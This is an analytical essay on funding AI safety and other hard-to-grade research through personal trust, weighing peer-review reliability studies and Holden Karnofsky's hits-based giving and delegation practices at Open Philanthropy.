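# Personal trust as a basis for funding research whose quality is hard to judge

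## Background: paying for research that nobody can yet grade

Personal trust here means a funder's confidence in a person's judgment, values and ability. The funder gains this confidence by knowing the person, or from someone who does, and treats it as evidence in favor of a grant. Probably every funder relies on personal trust a little. In a few young research fields, especially AI safety, some funders rely on it a good deal and defend doing so.

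Suppose two applicants each ask for a year's salary to study how an AI system might conceal its aims from its developers. Both proposals are plausible, and the funder cannot rank them. The funder has worked alongside one applicant for two years and has never met the other. People disagree about whether the funder may consider acquaintance, meaning first-hand knowledge of a person from working with, talking to or living near them. Supporters think acquaintance is information, and that ignoring it leads to worse grants. Critics suspect that the funder would feel surer of the colleague whether or not the colleague was better, and they object that the stranger loses for a reason outside the stranger's control.

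The decision is usually made by a grantmaker, who investigates possible grants and recommends which ones to make. (Many foundations use the title "program officer".) *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the job based on interviews with people who do it. It is an insider's account, because 80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Grantmakers spend much of their time looking for people to fund, at conferences or in new papers, and sometimes they think of a project first and then look for someone to run it. Once they have a proposal, they must judge how much good the project would do if it went well, and how well these particular people would carry it out.

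In some areas of philanthropy, a rough cost-effectiveness calculation helps a lot in judging a project. In AI safety, according to the guide, grantmakers mostly use a mixture of personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the outcomes of similar grants. They know that applicants may shade the truth, so they also ask former close colleagues and neutral experts about them. Even a grantmaker who has never met the applicant therefore routinely relies on personal trust indirectly, by asking people who have worked closely with the applicant.

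### A field without agreed standards

People who defend relying on gut feeling to fund AI safety research usually start by claiming that the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its problems, its methods or what counts as a result. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Before Newton, on Kuhn's account, students of light belonged to rival schools, and each writer rebuilt the subject from the foundations and chose whichever observations suited the school. A science settles down when one achievement impresses enough people to become a model for further work, which Kuhn called a "paradigm". The next generation inherits from it a set of puzzles and a shared sense of what a solution looks like. Kuhn called the work that follows "normal science", and its practitioners can grade one another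 because they largely share the same problems and standards. Before a field has a paradigm, researchers who judge a piece of work are also partly judging the school it came from.

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, resembles that earlier period in some ways. Its researchers most fear failures in systems more capable than today's. They disagree about what would go wrong, and therefore about which present-day results should reassure anyone. The field's output is also so varied that it is hard to think of one standard for judging it all. The work that 80,000 Hours counts among the field's most influential includes *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future; a graph by the evaluation group METR of the tasks that AI systems can complete; and a political campaign that stopped a moratorium on state-level AI laws.

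The label fits some of these better than others. METR's graph is a measurement, so another team can dispute the choice of tasks or rerun the models. Some people think that parts of AI safety have become ordinary empirical science, such as tests of what models can do and experiments on whether a monitoring system catches a model that misbehaves. A competent stranger can assess such an experiment about as well as any other in machine learning. If they are right, a funder who calls the whole field "pre-paradigmatic" is claiming latitude that only some of its grants need. But two researchers can agree that a measurement is sound and still disagree about whether it bears on the safety of a much more capable system, which is what the funder wants to know. Both points seem correct, which suggests asking about the state of each line of work, one grant at a time.

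### How far expert reviewers agree

A funder who would rather not rely on personal acquaintance can look at an applicant's track record, the past work that a stranger can inspect. But many AI safety grants go to people who are still working out their careers and have short records, and even a long record needs interpreting where researchers disagree about what counts as a result. The remaining option is to have a panel of experts score the proposal. There is a large body of evidence on this method, nearly all of it from established sciences.

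Some of that evidence came out of an earlier dispute over personal connections in peer review. Boudreau recounts in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that critics in the US Congress in the 1970s portrayed reviewing at the National Science Foundation (NSF) as an "old boy" system that served insular professional networks. The National Academy of Sciences asked a group of sociologists to investigate. For their 1981 article *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon took 150 NSF proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of them funded, and had about a dozen new experts score each one. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, so reviewers agreed to a degree, but chance also played a part, since 25 to 30 percent of the proposals would have landed on the other side of the funding line under the new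 scores.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found much less agreement. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States, using 25 real applications for its standard project grant, the R01. They removed the names of investigators and institutions but left the science unchanged. Forty-three reviewers with NIH experience, matched to the applications by expertise, wrote 83 reviews, a little over three per application. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. For the overall score it was 0.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. It was also 0.00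 for the number of strengths and 0.02 for the number of weaknesses.

Pier's explanation, in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, is that each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but the reviewers had no common way of turning a given number of weaknesses into a score. The same research group also ran four mock panels and found that discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

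A serious objection to treating the zero as a verdict on peer review is that all 25 projects eventually won NIH funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision (for those nine, the team used the earlier, unsuccessful version). Reviewers who can tell strong applications from weak ones may still fail to rank applications of similar quality. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed 72 biomedical applications that covered the whole range of quality. Across all 72, inter-rater reliability for a single reviewer was 0.37. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, the estimate fell, in several cases to exactly zero, although the reviewers and their scores were the same. Pier and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for a full pool of applicants.

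Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments and related studies and concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking the rest. That makes peer review less helpful to funders, whose hard decisions are mostly among good applications.

The best recent figures for ordinary, unselected applications come from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of one reviewer's score, measured by the intraclass correlation, lay between 0.18 and 0.29, close to the values around 0.2 that *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gathers from earlier work. Averaging the scores of several reviewers raises reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* independent reviewers' scores has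 reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At the Norwegian Cancer Society, where *r* was 0.29 and each application had between four and five reviewers, this gives 0.65. At the Foundation Dam, another of the funders, it gives 0.50. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application and Dam fourteen.

These numbers are the fair benchmark for personal trust. Someone who cites Pier's zero to argue that private confidence in a colleague is a better guide is comparing that confidence with peer review at its worst, and has not yet put a number on the confidence. However, the benchmark measures agreement between reviewers, which is not the same as accuracy. The reliability of a signal is the share of the real variation in quality that it captures. Agreement can stand in for reliability only if it comes from a shared ability to recognise quality,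 rather than from a shared fashion that leads reviewers to the same wrong judgment.

Although other studies find low agreement among reviewers, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European fellowship and training program, reports high agreement. The experts, usually three per proposal, gave similar scores even before they met to discuss it. This may be partly because the proposals were very good. If reviewers all give high marks to excellent proposals, their scores will be close even if they have no idea which proposal is best.

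In a Norwegian study, Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers whom a funder had picked for their knowledge of the topic to agree more than general panel members. These reviewers disagreed more, by about 15 percent of the average disagreement. This fits Boudreau's argument that experts judge new work with existing knowledge. In a mature area, their training overlaps enough to give them common reference points. Nearer the frontier it overlaps less, and small differences in background lead equally qualified people to notice different things. If Boudreau is right, agreement should be even lower in a pre-paradigmatic field. This is a prediction, since the data come from medicine, physics and other settled disciplines, but it is the strongest support for personal trust in the peer-review literature.

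### Whether the scores predict anything

Agreement between reviewers matters less if their scores, though noisy, still pick out better research. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of this. The NIH's procedure, which *NIH Peer Review* by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso describes in detail, suits such a test. A panel scores each application, the NIH converts the score into a percentile (lower is better), and each institute funds applications roughly in that order until its money runs out. Li and Agha took 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 and counted the publications, citations and patents that followed. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and held constant the investigator's previous publications and grants, degrees and institution.

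Better scores went with better results. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents. For papers among the most-cited 0.1 percent of their year, the drop was 22 percent. The panels had evidently picked up something that was not in the investigator's CV, and their scores were most informative near the top. This is evidence against the view that committees cannot recognize exceptional work. That view appeals to supporters of hits-based giving, who accept many failed grants because they expect a few very large successes to do most of the good.

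In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Scores still correlated with output, but they accounted for about 1 percent of its variation. If one grant is picked from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could just as well identify the top fifth of applications and choose among them by lottery.

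The two analyses are compatible. A slight improvement in the odds is real and worth having for a large public agency, which can benefit from it across a hundred thousand grants, but it is close to useless to a grantmaker choosing between two proposals.

Three features of Li and Agha's study limit what we can learn from it about trust. It covered only funded grants, so it cannot show whether panels rejected brilliant applications. It measured success by citations, publications and patents, which presupposes that a field roughly agrees on what deserves citing. A pre-paradigmatic field lacks that agreement, and a high citation count there may show only that a school of thought is large. Finally, the NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, and the NIH asks them to judge the investigator's skill as one of five criteria. Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' visible record but not for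 what reviewers had learned about them over years of conferences and shared students. Some of the insight they credit to peer review may therefore come from knowing the applicant personally. Pier's reviewers, who were not given names, showed no agreement, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the names.

### Proposals that a machine can write

Since 2023, language models have raised a further doubt about written proposals. An applicant used to need weeks to produce a clear, complete and confident plan, and funders could infer something from that effort. Producing such a plan now takes little effort. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher who says these tools had disappointed them in the past describes letting one draft an application. The draft flowed better than the researcher's own version,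 did not read as obviously artificial, and might have won money with some polishing.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) warns that if anyone can produce polished writing, polish becomes weaker evidence of competence, but reviewers go on rewarding it and applicants compete on surface quality. The argument is sound as far as it goes, though polish was never very reliable evidence. Azoulay and colleagues had already described "grantsmanship", the skill of pleasing a panel regardless of the quality of the ideas, and the industry of consultants and seminars around it. The 2026 paper also concedes that a good scientist who writes poor English can now submit a proposal that does justice to the idea. For that applicant, the proposal has become more informative.

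*AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), cites data from 12 funders around the world showing that applications rose by 57 percent in the period after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, the institute's director, James Wilsdon, infers from the timing that generative AI probably accounts for a significant part of the rise. More applications mean less attention for each, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

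The main evidence on content is a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 public awards at the NSF and NIH from 2021 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) summarizes the study's finding that as the use of language models rose, ideas became more generic and often repeated earlier projects. The study's preprint, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), adds that the confidential proposals came from two large research universities and included unfunded and pending ones, which are rarely available to such studies.

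More similar proposals are presumably harder for reviewers to tell apart, but none of this work tests this directly. A direct test would check whether reviewers agree less now than before 2023, or whether their scores predict output less well. The Norwegian data extend to 2024 and show disagreement falling slightly over the decade, though a straight line fitted to eleven years of data could easily hide a recent rise.

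According to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*, Wilsdon and Geraint Rees of University College London want funders to move away from written proposals and judge the past performance of investigators and their teams. Funders would then judge the person more than the project, as defenders of personal trust would wish, but they would rely on the track record, which strangers can check. When an applicant has no record yet, a funder who gives up on proposals has little to go on except what somebody happens to know about the applicant.

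### Three jobs that trust does

People who argue about trust in funding often confuse three decisions. First, a foundation or donor has to choose a grantmaker, which means trusting that person to spend other people's money well. The 80,000 Hours guide notes that funders struggle to hire because they set such a high bar for whom they will trust with millions of dollars. Second, the grantmaker has to choose a grantee. The guide gives an example, blended from real cases, of an applicant whose last project collapsed because he or she screamed at subordinates. The applicant has since taken anger-management training, and the present team seems content. To judge how much risk remains, the grantmaker has to assess the applicant's character, which can't be done from a research plan. Third, somebody has to decide how much freedom the grantee will have after the award, and so whether to give unrestricted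 money or to attach milestones and pay for only part of the work.

Evidence that trust serves one of these purposes well is not evidence that it serves the others, as a well-known story in the literature shows. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the reviewers liked two and unanimously opposed the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH made the grant but urged Capecchi to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later, the reviewers of his renewal told him they were glad he had ignored the advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed.

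The story supports leaving a scientist free after the award, but not choosing grantees by acquaintance, because a panel had chosen Capecchi by scoring an application. It also does not show a funder deciding to trust him, since he acted against the NIH's advice. It is a single case, and scientists who took the same risk and lost their funding rarely go on to describe it in a Nobel memoir.

A foundation may have excellent reasons to trust a grantmaker whose past grants turned out well, but those reasons don't show that the grantmaker should prefer applicants who are friends. A funder can also choose an applicant because it knows them well and still insist on quarterly milestones.

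People disagree most about using personal trust to choose grantees. Defenders say that when nobody can yet tell good research from bad, a funder should use the best evidence available. They think close knowledge of how people reason, what they care about and what they do when a project goes wrong is better evidence than a proposal or a short list of papers. They also argue that a funder who waits for proof that would satisfy a stranger will miss the unusual people whose work matters most.

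Critics reply that knowing applicants personally makes funders feel competent to judge their research but doesn't show that they are. If nobody can grade the research, nobody can check whether the trusted applicants do better work than the others would have done, and the funder's confidence may reflect little more than shared friends and opinions. Capable researchers the funder doesn't know go without money, and the funder never learns what research they would have done.

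## How Open Philanthropy delegates decisions to people it trusts

Holden Karnofsky has given one of the fullest defenses of funding based on personal trust. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, led it for years and left in 2024. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence that any reader can check. Open Philanthropy started as a GiveWell project for two donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who wanted to give away billions of dollars in their lifetimes. Two people cannot study every possible grant in fields as different as prison reform and AI safety, so they have to rely on other people's judgment, and choosing those people is hard.

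Karnofsky worked out an answer in two essays. *Hits-based giving* (2016) explains why a funder might want to make grants that look unwise to most people, and *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) discusses who should choose them.

### Grants that will probably fail

A grant's expected value is the average good its possible outcomes would do, weighted by their probabilities. Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. The safe one would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The risky one has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Since 10 percent of 5,000 is 500, a funder who wants to do the most good on average has no reason to prefer either. If success would prevent 6,000 deaths instead, the funder should choose the risky grant.

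The arithmetic does not favor risk in general, but Karnofsky expects the best grants to be risky for other reasons. Philanthropists need neither profits nor votes, so they can tolerate failures that would ruin a company or embarrass a government. Venture capitalists already accept many failed companies because a few enormous successes pay for them. Some of philanthropy's largest achievements also began as gambles. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, on the advice of the activist Margaret Sanger, paid for early research behind the contraceptive pill.

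The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. Karnofsky started from a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, and in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he acknowledged that the cases were cherry-picked. They show how large a success can be but not how many similar gambles failed for each one that succeeded, and a funder needs to know both.

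If the true chance of success is 2 percent rather than 10, the risky grant prevents 100 deaths on average, a fifth as many as the safe one. A funder who sees it fail learns almost nothing about which figure was right. Such estimates will tend to be too high, because funders pick the proposals that look best, and some look best only because somebody overestimated them.

### From long shots to trusted people

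Karnofsky then argues that a future hit is probably neglected when a funder first considers it, because if most funders could see its promise, one of them would already have paid for it. Good evidence usually takes years of well-funded work, so a neglected idea rarely has much, and most people who hear about it will be skeptical. A funder who insists on strong evidence, likely success or expert agreement will therefore reject the best opportunities along with the worst.

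Experts still matter to Karnofsky, who would worry if nobody with long experience of an issue shared Open Philanthropy's view of it. But when experts disagree, he wants the funder to learn enough to take a side. He also accepts that such grants will often seem overconfident and badly informed to outsiders, who may be right.

Karnofsky replaces the rules that the funder has given up with deep knowledge of a field, including its organizations and people. A funder without that knowledge may pay for work that another funder was about to support, or fund an idea that others had good reasons to reject. Most donors don't have time to acquire this knowledge in even one field, but they can instead form a "high-trust relationship" with someone who has it.

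Under this approach, a funder should have few decision-makers, since a compromise among many people is usually defensible but seldom extraordinary. The funder should question staff closely at first, and less as trust builds. It should give strong leaders money with few or no conditions. In Karnofsky's ideal case, a trusted staff member who knows a cause deeply wants to back someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea seems strange to Karnofsky, but when he raises objections, the staff member has already thought carefully about them.

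Trust also affects what a funder hears. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that much of the most valuable information is about who in a field does good work and who doesn't, and that people share it only with those they trust. He therefore encouraged program officers to spend a lot of time with people in their fields, including over dinners at Open Philanthropy's expense. These relationships can also mislead program officers, because nearly everyone who advises a funder hopes for money now or later. Karnofsky repeated a joke that philanthropists never tell a bad joke, because everybody laughs at all of them. Program officers who take criticism badly will hear very little of it, and he considered taking it badly one of the worst faults they could have.

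### Friends as advisers and applicants

In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky wrote that he had befriended and lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He spent much of his time with people whose values and ways of reasoning were closest to his own. Program officers often had deeper ties to possible grantees than he did, because Open Philanthropy had sought out staff with strong connections in their fields. He admitted that staff sometimes struggled to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and that this greatly increased the risk of bias.

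He still refused to bar friends from advising him or seeking money. A bar would have shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and in hits-based giving a single exclusion can greatly reduce the good a funder does. If one hit does as much good as a hundred ordinary grants, a ban that saves enough money for ten ordinary grants but loses one hit leaves the funder far worse off.

This is a good argument against a ban, but not an argument for preferring friends. Money and attention that go to friends cannot go to strangers, whose ideas could also become hits. Karnofsky counts the hits a funder would lose by excluding friends, but not the ones it already loses because nobody on the staff knows the applicant. If a few projects do most of the good, those losses matter just as much.

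Karnofsky listed five safeguards. Staff would always tell decision-makers about relevant connections. They would actively look for other viewpoints and the best counterarguments before deciding. Key staff would try to understand the most important issues themselves, as far as was practical, rather than depend on the judgment of friends and advisers. Staff would also ask how their relationships might be distorting their view, and seek input from colleagues who had no such relationships.

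The first and last of these are the most useful because they involve someone else. People who ask themselves whether a friendship is distorting their judgment have to use that same judgment to answer. All five leave the decision with the person who has the friendship. Karnofsky expected that, even with these precautions, he would sometimes want to recommend grants that many of his friends strongly supported and few people outside his circle found interesting.

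In June 2016 Karnofsky welcomed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on five technical problems by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. His post describes four of the authors as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Any machine-learning researcher could read the paper and form a view of it, so friendship was not the only evidence available. But the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy decide what mattered in AI safety were also doing research in the field.

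In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published a month after the essay on hits, Karnofsky listed an "echo chamber" among the risks of making AI a priority, since close advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's views. Open Philanthropy had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers with whom it had no strong relationship, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and spoke with 25 of them. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected were highly skeptical declined to talk. People who think a question is silly are less willing to discuss it, so a funder who looks for critics this way will probably underestimate how many there are.

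### Three ways to choose a malaria grant

In the 2017 essay, Karnofsky imagines a donor deciding whether to fund research into new malaria treatments. With a project-based approach, a program officer finds the research and explains how it will work, and the donor judges whether it is likely to succeed. With a people-based approach, the program officer becomes convinced, and the donor trusts the officer enough to agree without knowing the details. With a process-based approach, the donor invites proposals, asks a technical board to rate each one on several criteria, and combines the ratings by a method chosen in advance. Many funders mix the three approaches.

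Karnofsky objects to the project-based approach because the person who decides knows the least. For example, the donor knows less about malaria than the program officer, who knows less about the project than the researchers do. Wealthy donors seldom work full-time on any one cause, and they have no quick way to measure how a grant is going. Program officers learn to bring them grants that are easy to justify, even when they privately think others are better, which wastes much of the expertise the donor hired them for.

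A formal process uses more expertise, but Karnofsky thinks applicants learn to write for the criteria, and in a competitive field they may have to. He also finds such processes slow and too rigid to support good ideas their designers didn't anticipate. His last objection is that averaging many people's judgments leaves less room for one person's unusual judgment. Li and Agha's NIH results count somewhat against this objection, since the panels were best at judging the strongest applications. Karnofsky thinks formal processes suit governments, which need to avoid unfairness and low-quality work more than they need hits.

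He prefers the people-based approach because it gives the decision to whoever has the most knowledge. But he concedes that it depends on picking the right people, and he knows of no reliable way to evaluate someone reasonably quickly. From its experience of hiring, Open Philanthropy had come to think that the only good way was to work with a person for an extended period. He also acknowledges that deference leaves people free to decide arbitrarily, for instance by favoring their friends. And a funder who looks for "general impressiveness" will end up with people who have already succeeded, working in fields that are already popular, which defeats the purpose of looking for neglected causes.

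The concession about evaluating people matters more than Karnofsky suggests. He told Wiblin and Harris that Open Philanthropy used work trials, in which candidates completed a realistic assignment alongside the staff, because it considered interviews so unreliable. A program officer who has met an applicant at a few conferences, or shares friends with them, has no comparable evidence. By the standard Karnofsky applied to his own hiring, much of what passes for knowing someone would not count as good evidence about their work.

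Karnofsky was also more careful about hiring than the phrase "people-based" suggests. Experienced foundations often advise new donors to hire people they already know and trust. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy took roughly the opposite view and advised donors to search slowly. GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* described the choice of Chloe Cockburn, who would recommend at least $5 million a year in criminal justice grants, as higher-stakes than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made.

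### The 50/40/10 rule

Once Open Philanthropy has hired a program officer, it needs a way to check whether its trust still makes sense. Results don't help much, because they come so slowly and rarely that an excellent program officer could easily look like a bad one for years. For example, ten independent grants, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit, have about a 35 percent chance of producing no hits at all (0.9^10).

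Karnofsky therefore proposed checking the officer's reasoning on part of the portfolio, under what he called the 50/40/10 rule. The people who approve grants, at that time Karnofsky and Tuna, should understand at least 50 percent of an officer's portfolio fairly well and be excited about it. For another 40 percent, they need only see how they might be excited about the grants if they knew more. On the last 10 percent, they defer entirely to the officer, so long as the possible harm is manageable.

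Suppose an officer recommends 20 grants of $250,000 each, for a total of $5 million:

| Share of portfolio | Grants | Amount | What the approvers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | $2.5 million | To find the case convincing |
| 40 percent | 8 | $2 million | To see how more knowledge might convince them |
| 10 percent | 2 | $0.5 million | To see no serious danger |

For the last two grants, the officer sends a short email. If the approvers see no major red flag and do not reply within 24 hours, the grant goes ahead.

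Karnofsky explained to Wiblin and Harris that the shares refer to dollars, which matters when grants differ in size. The same $5 million could consist of one grant of $2.5 million, fifteen that share $2 million, and four of $125,000 each. This portfolio would satisfy the rule even if the approvers found only the largest grant convincing. They would then have examined half the money but only one of the officer's twenty judgments about people.

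Another weakness of this rule is that the program officer has a lot of influence over which grants the approvers examine closely and which go through on a short email, whereas an auditor chooses which accounts to inspect. An officer who wants to fund a friend's weak proposal can do so most easily in the last 10 percent. Good judgment on the ten grants that the approvers understand is some evidence of good judgment on the other ten, but it would be better evidence if the approvers chose at random which ten to examine.

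Karnofsky treats grantees in a similar way. Even when Open Philanthropy is mainly betting on a person, it first asks for an outline of the planned projects, to see whether the person shares its goals and what the money would add. If the outline looks sensible, it tends to give the money without conditions, so that the grantee is free to change plans.

The current procedure is similar, though Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* contains no fixed percentages. A grant usually requires an investigation of one to three months, a written case, and approval from the investigator's manager and senior leadership. Some senior program staff can spend a small pool of money without the standard approval. After a grant is made, investigators typically ask the grantee for updates roughly every six months.

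### The essay and its later version

Coefficient Giving has since published a new page, also titled *Hits-Based Giving*, that draws on the 2016 essay. The new page keeps the practice of deferring to the staff who know a cause best, the willingness to act without consensus, the $1 million example and the comparison with venture capital. But it presents the method more cautiously. The 2016 essay suggested that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, whereas Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and counts this as a practical reason to favor safer grants.

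Coefficient Giving's page gives three demands much more prominence than before. The organization looks for people with strong track records, and reports that past performance predicts future results. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and does not fund a project if staff cannot tell what success would look like. Investigators also forecast a grant's chances of success and track their forecasts, which may or may not improve their judgment. Karnofsky was already describing these forecasts in 2018, before the page was written.

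These demands make funding depend somewhat less on personal trust and more on things a stranger can inspect. They probably have less effect in a pre-paradigmatic field, where a researcher can meet a clear goal, such as delivering a paper by June, while other researchers still disagree about whether the paper is useful.

The new page has no counterpart to the passage on friends and conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving still lists Karnofsky's original publicly, as *Hits-Based Giving (2016)*, with a note that some content may be outdated. A separate page, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships that could affect them, including close friends, romantic partners and professional mentors, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can range from telling the other approvers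 to having an independent reviewer assess the grant or having the investigator withdraw. Open Philanthropy had a very similar policy before it changed its name, and gave investigating a grant to "a friend or romantic partner" as an example of a conflict.

This is stricter than the five safeguards of 2016, because someone other than the investigator makes the recommendation. It is compatible with Karnofsky's refusal to exclude friends, since the friend can still apply and only the investigator steps back. But if the investigator learned something from two years of working with an applicant, an independent reviewer starts without that knowledge. The investigator could pass it on as a reference, and the reviewer would then have to decide how much to believe it.

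Coefficient Giving also describes three of its own hits, which offer only modest support for trusting people one knows. In 2017 it began making large grants to the protein designer David Baker, who later shared a Nobel Prize. His machine-learning methods were unproven, but he was already a leader in the field, and a stranger could have looked up his record. Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the movement to allow more housing construction in American cities. It gave more as the early activists proved credible, so part of that trust came after the results. The third hit is the campaign that won cage-free egg commitments from over 2,700 companies. Karnofsky wrote in the 2017 essay that Open Philanthropy identified a promising approach and then looked for people working on it. Coefficient Giving does not report how well its staff knew any of these people beforehand.

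### Trust in specialists and trust in grantees

In Karnofsky's ideal case, the funder trusts a program officer, who trusts a grantee. He justifies both by arguing that the person closest to the work knows most about it, but this argument is much stronger for trusting the program officer than for trusting the grantee.

One reason to trust a program officer's judgment over a grantee's is that the grantee wants the money. A program officer may be biased toward friends, but isn't asking for a salary from the grant. Program officers also see many projects and can compare them, while a grantee may know everything about one project and not know whether it is better than the others. And an officer who recommends 20 grants, with written reasons, gives the funder 20 chances to notice bad judgment, while a new grantee gives it one.

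So the argument gives a funder good reason to let a specialist choose among applicants and to let the chosen researchers run their own projects. Karnofsky can justify preferring applicants the specialist knows only if he also assumes that knowing people is a better guide to who will do good work than the other evidence available. He clearly believes something like this, but his own remarks on how hard people are to evaluate count against it.

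The two kinds of trust can exist separately. In a 2015 post, Open Philanthropy described the Sandler Foundation, which had no specialist program officers and put its effort into judging the leaders it might fund. Its staff had over 30 conversations about John Podesta before supporting him to start the Center for American Progress, a policy institute. For a nonprofit newsroom they wanted to create, they talked to 15 to 20 possible leaders and became seriously interested when they met Paul Steiger. The newsroom became ProPublica. The staff valued "good chemistry" with the leaders they backed, but they got much of their confidence by asking many other people, which a funder can do for a stranger as well as a friend. Open Philanthropy was impressed by the foundation's record, though not highly confident about it.

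In AI safety, the harder problem was identifying the specialists. A foundation that hires someone to work on criminal justice can ask people in a large, established field about the candidate. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky concluded that no academic or other field was the "locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He also called the effective altruism community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural peer group. Open Philanthropy therefore had to decide who counted as an expert as well as who deserved money, and it took much of its advice on both from one fairly small community. Agreement among advisers and applicants who learned the subject from each other is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

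Open Philanthropy also relied on expert review. It co-funded a 2015 call for AI safety proposals in which an expert panel selected the grantees. Karnofsky, the leading advocate of people-based giving, wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose. He accepted a panel for technical research because he thought AI researchers could judge the work better than his staff could.

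### Telling a hit from a mistake

Karnofsky is probably right that many hits look unjustified beforehand. Most bad ideas do too, so a funder needs to know how well looking unjustified predicts whether an idea will fail.

In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 proposals would become hits. Eight of those 10 look unjustified to an informed outsider, and so do 891 of the other 990. A funder who rejects everything that looks unjustified loses eight of the 10 hits, which is Karnofsky's point, and a strong one. But only eight of the 899 proposals that look unjustified are hits, or 0.9 percent, compared with 1 percent of all proposals. Looking unjustified therefore counts slightly against a proposal, and a funder who picked at random from this group would need about 112 grants, on average, to find one hit.

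The funder needs someone who can pick better than that. For one grant in ten to succeed, as in the $1 million example, the trusted person would have to be about twelve times as likely to recommend a proposal that would be a hit as one that would fail. A good program officer might manage it, but Karnofsky gives no evidence that any has, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy was too young to have much. The requirement would be lower if more of the proposals were hits, but the claim that hits look unjustified doesn't help anyone meet it.

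Karnofsky does offer ways to distinguish a hits-based funder from an arrogant one. The hits-based funder admits uncertainty, works hard to understand the case against an idea, and treats other people honestly. Funders should do all of this, and it ought to prevent some mistakes, but a modest, well-read and honest person can still back a bad idea. A staff member who has an answer to each of Karnofsky's objections can also be wrong. The answers might come from a deep understanding of the field, or from years spent among people who raise the same objections and accept the same answers.

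Karnofsky's argument can also make a funder too ready to dismiss criticism. If outsiders will object to good and bad grants alike, their general disapproval carries little information, and the funder can reasonably discount it. But a specific objection, such as that an experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations, applies to that grant and not to every unusual one, and the funder cannot answer it by trusting the applicant.

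## What knowing someone can tell a funder

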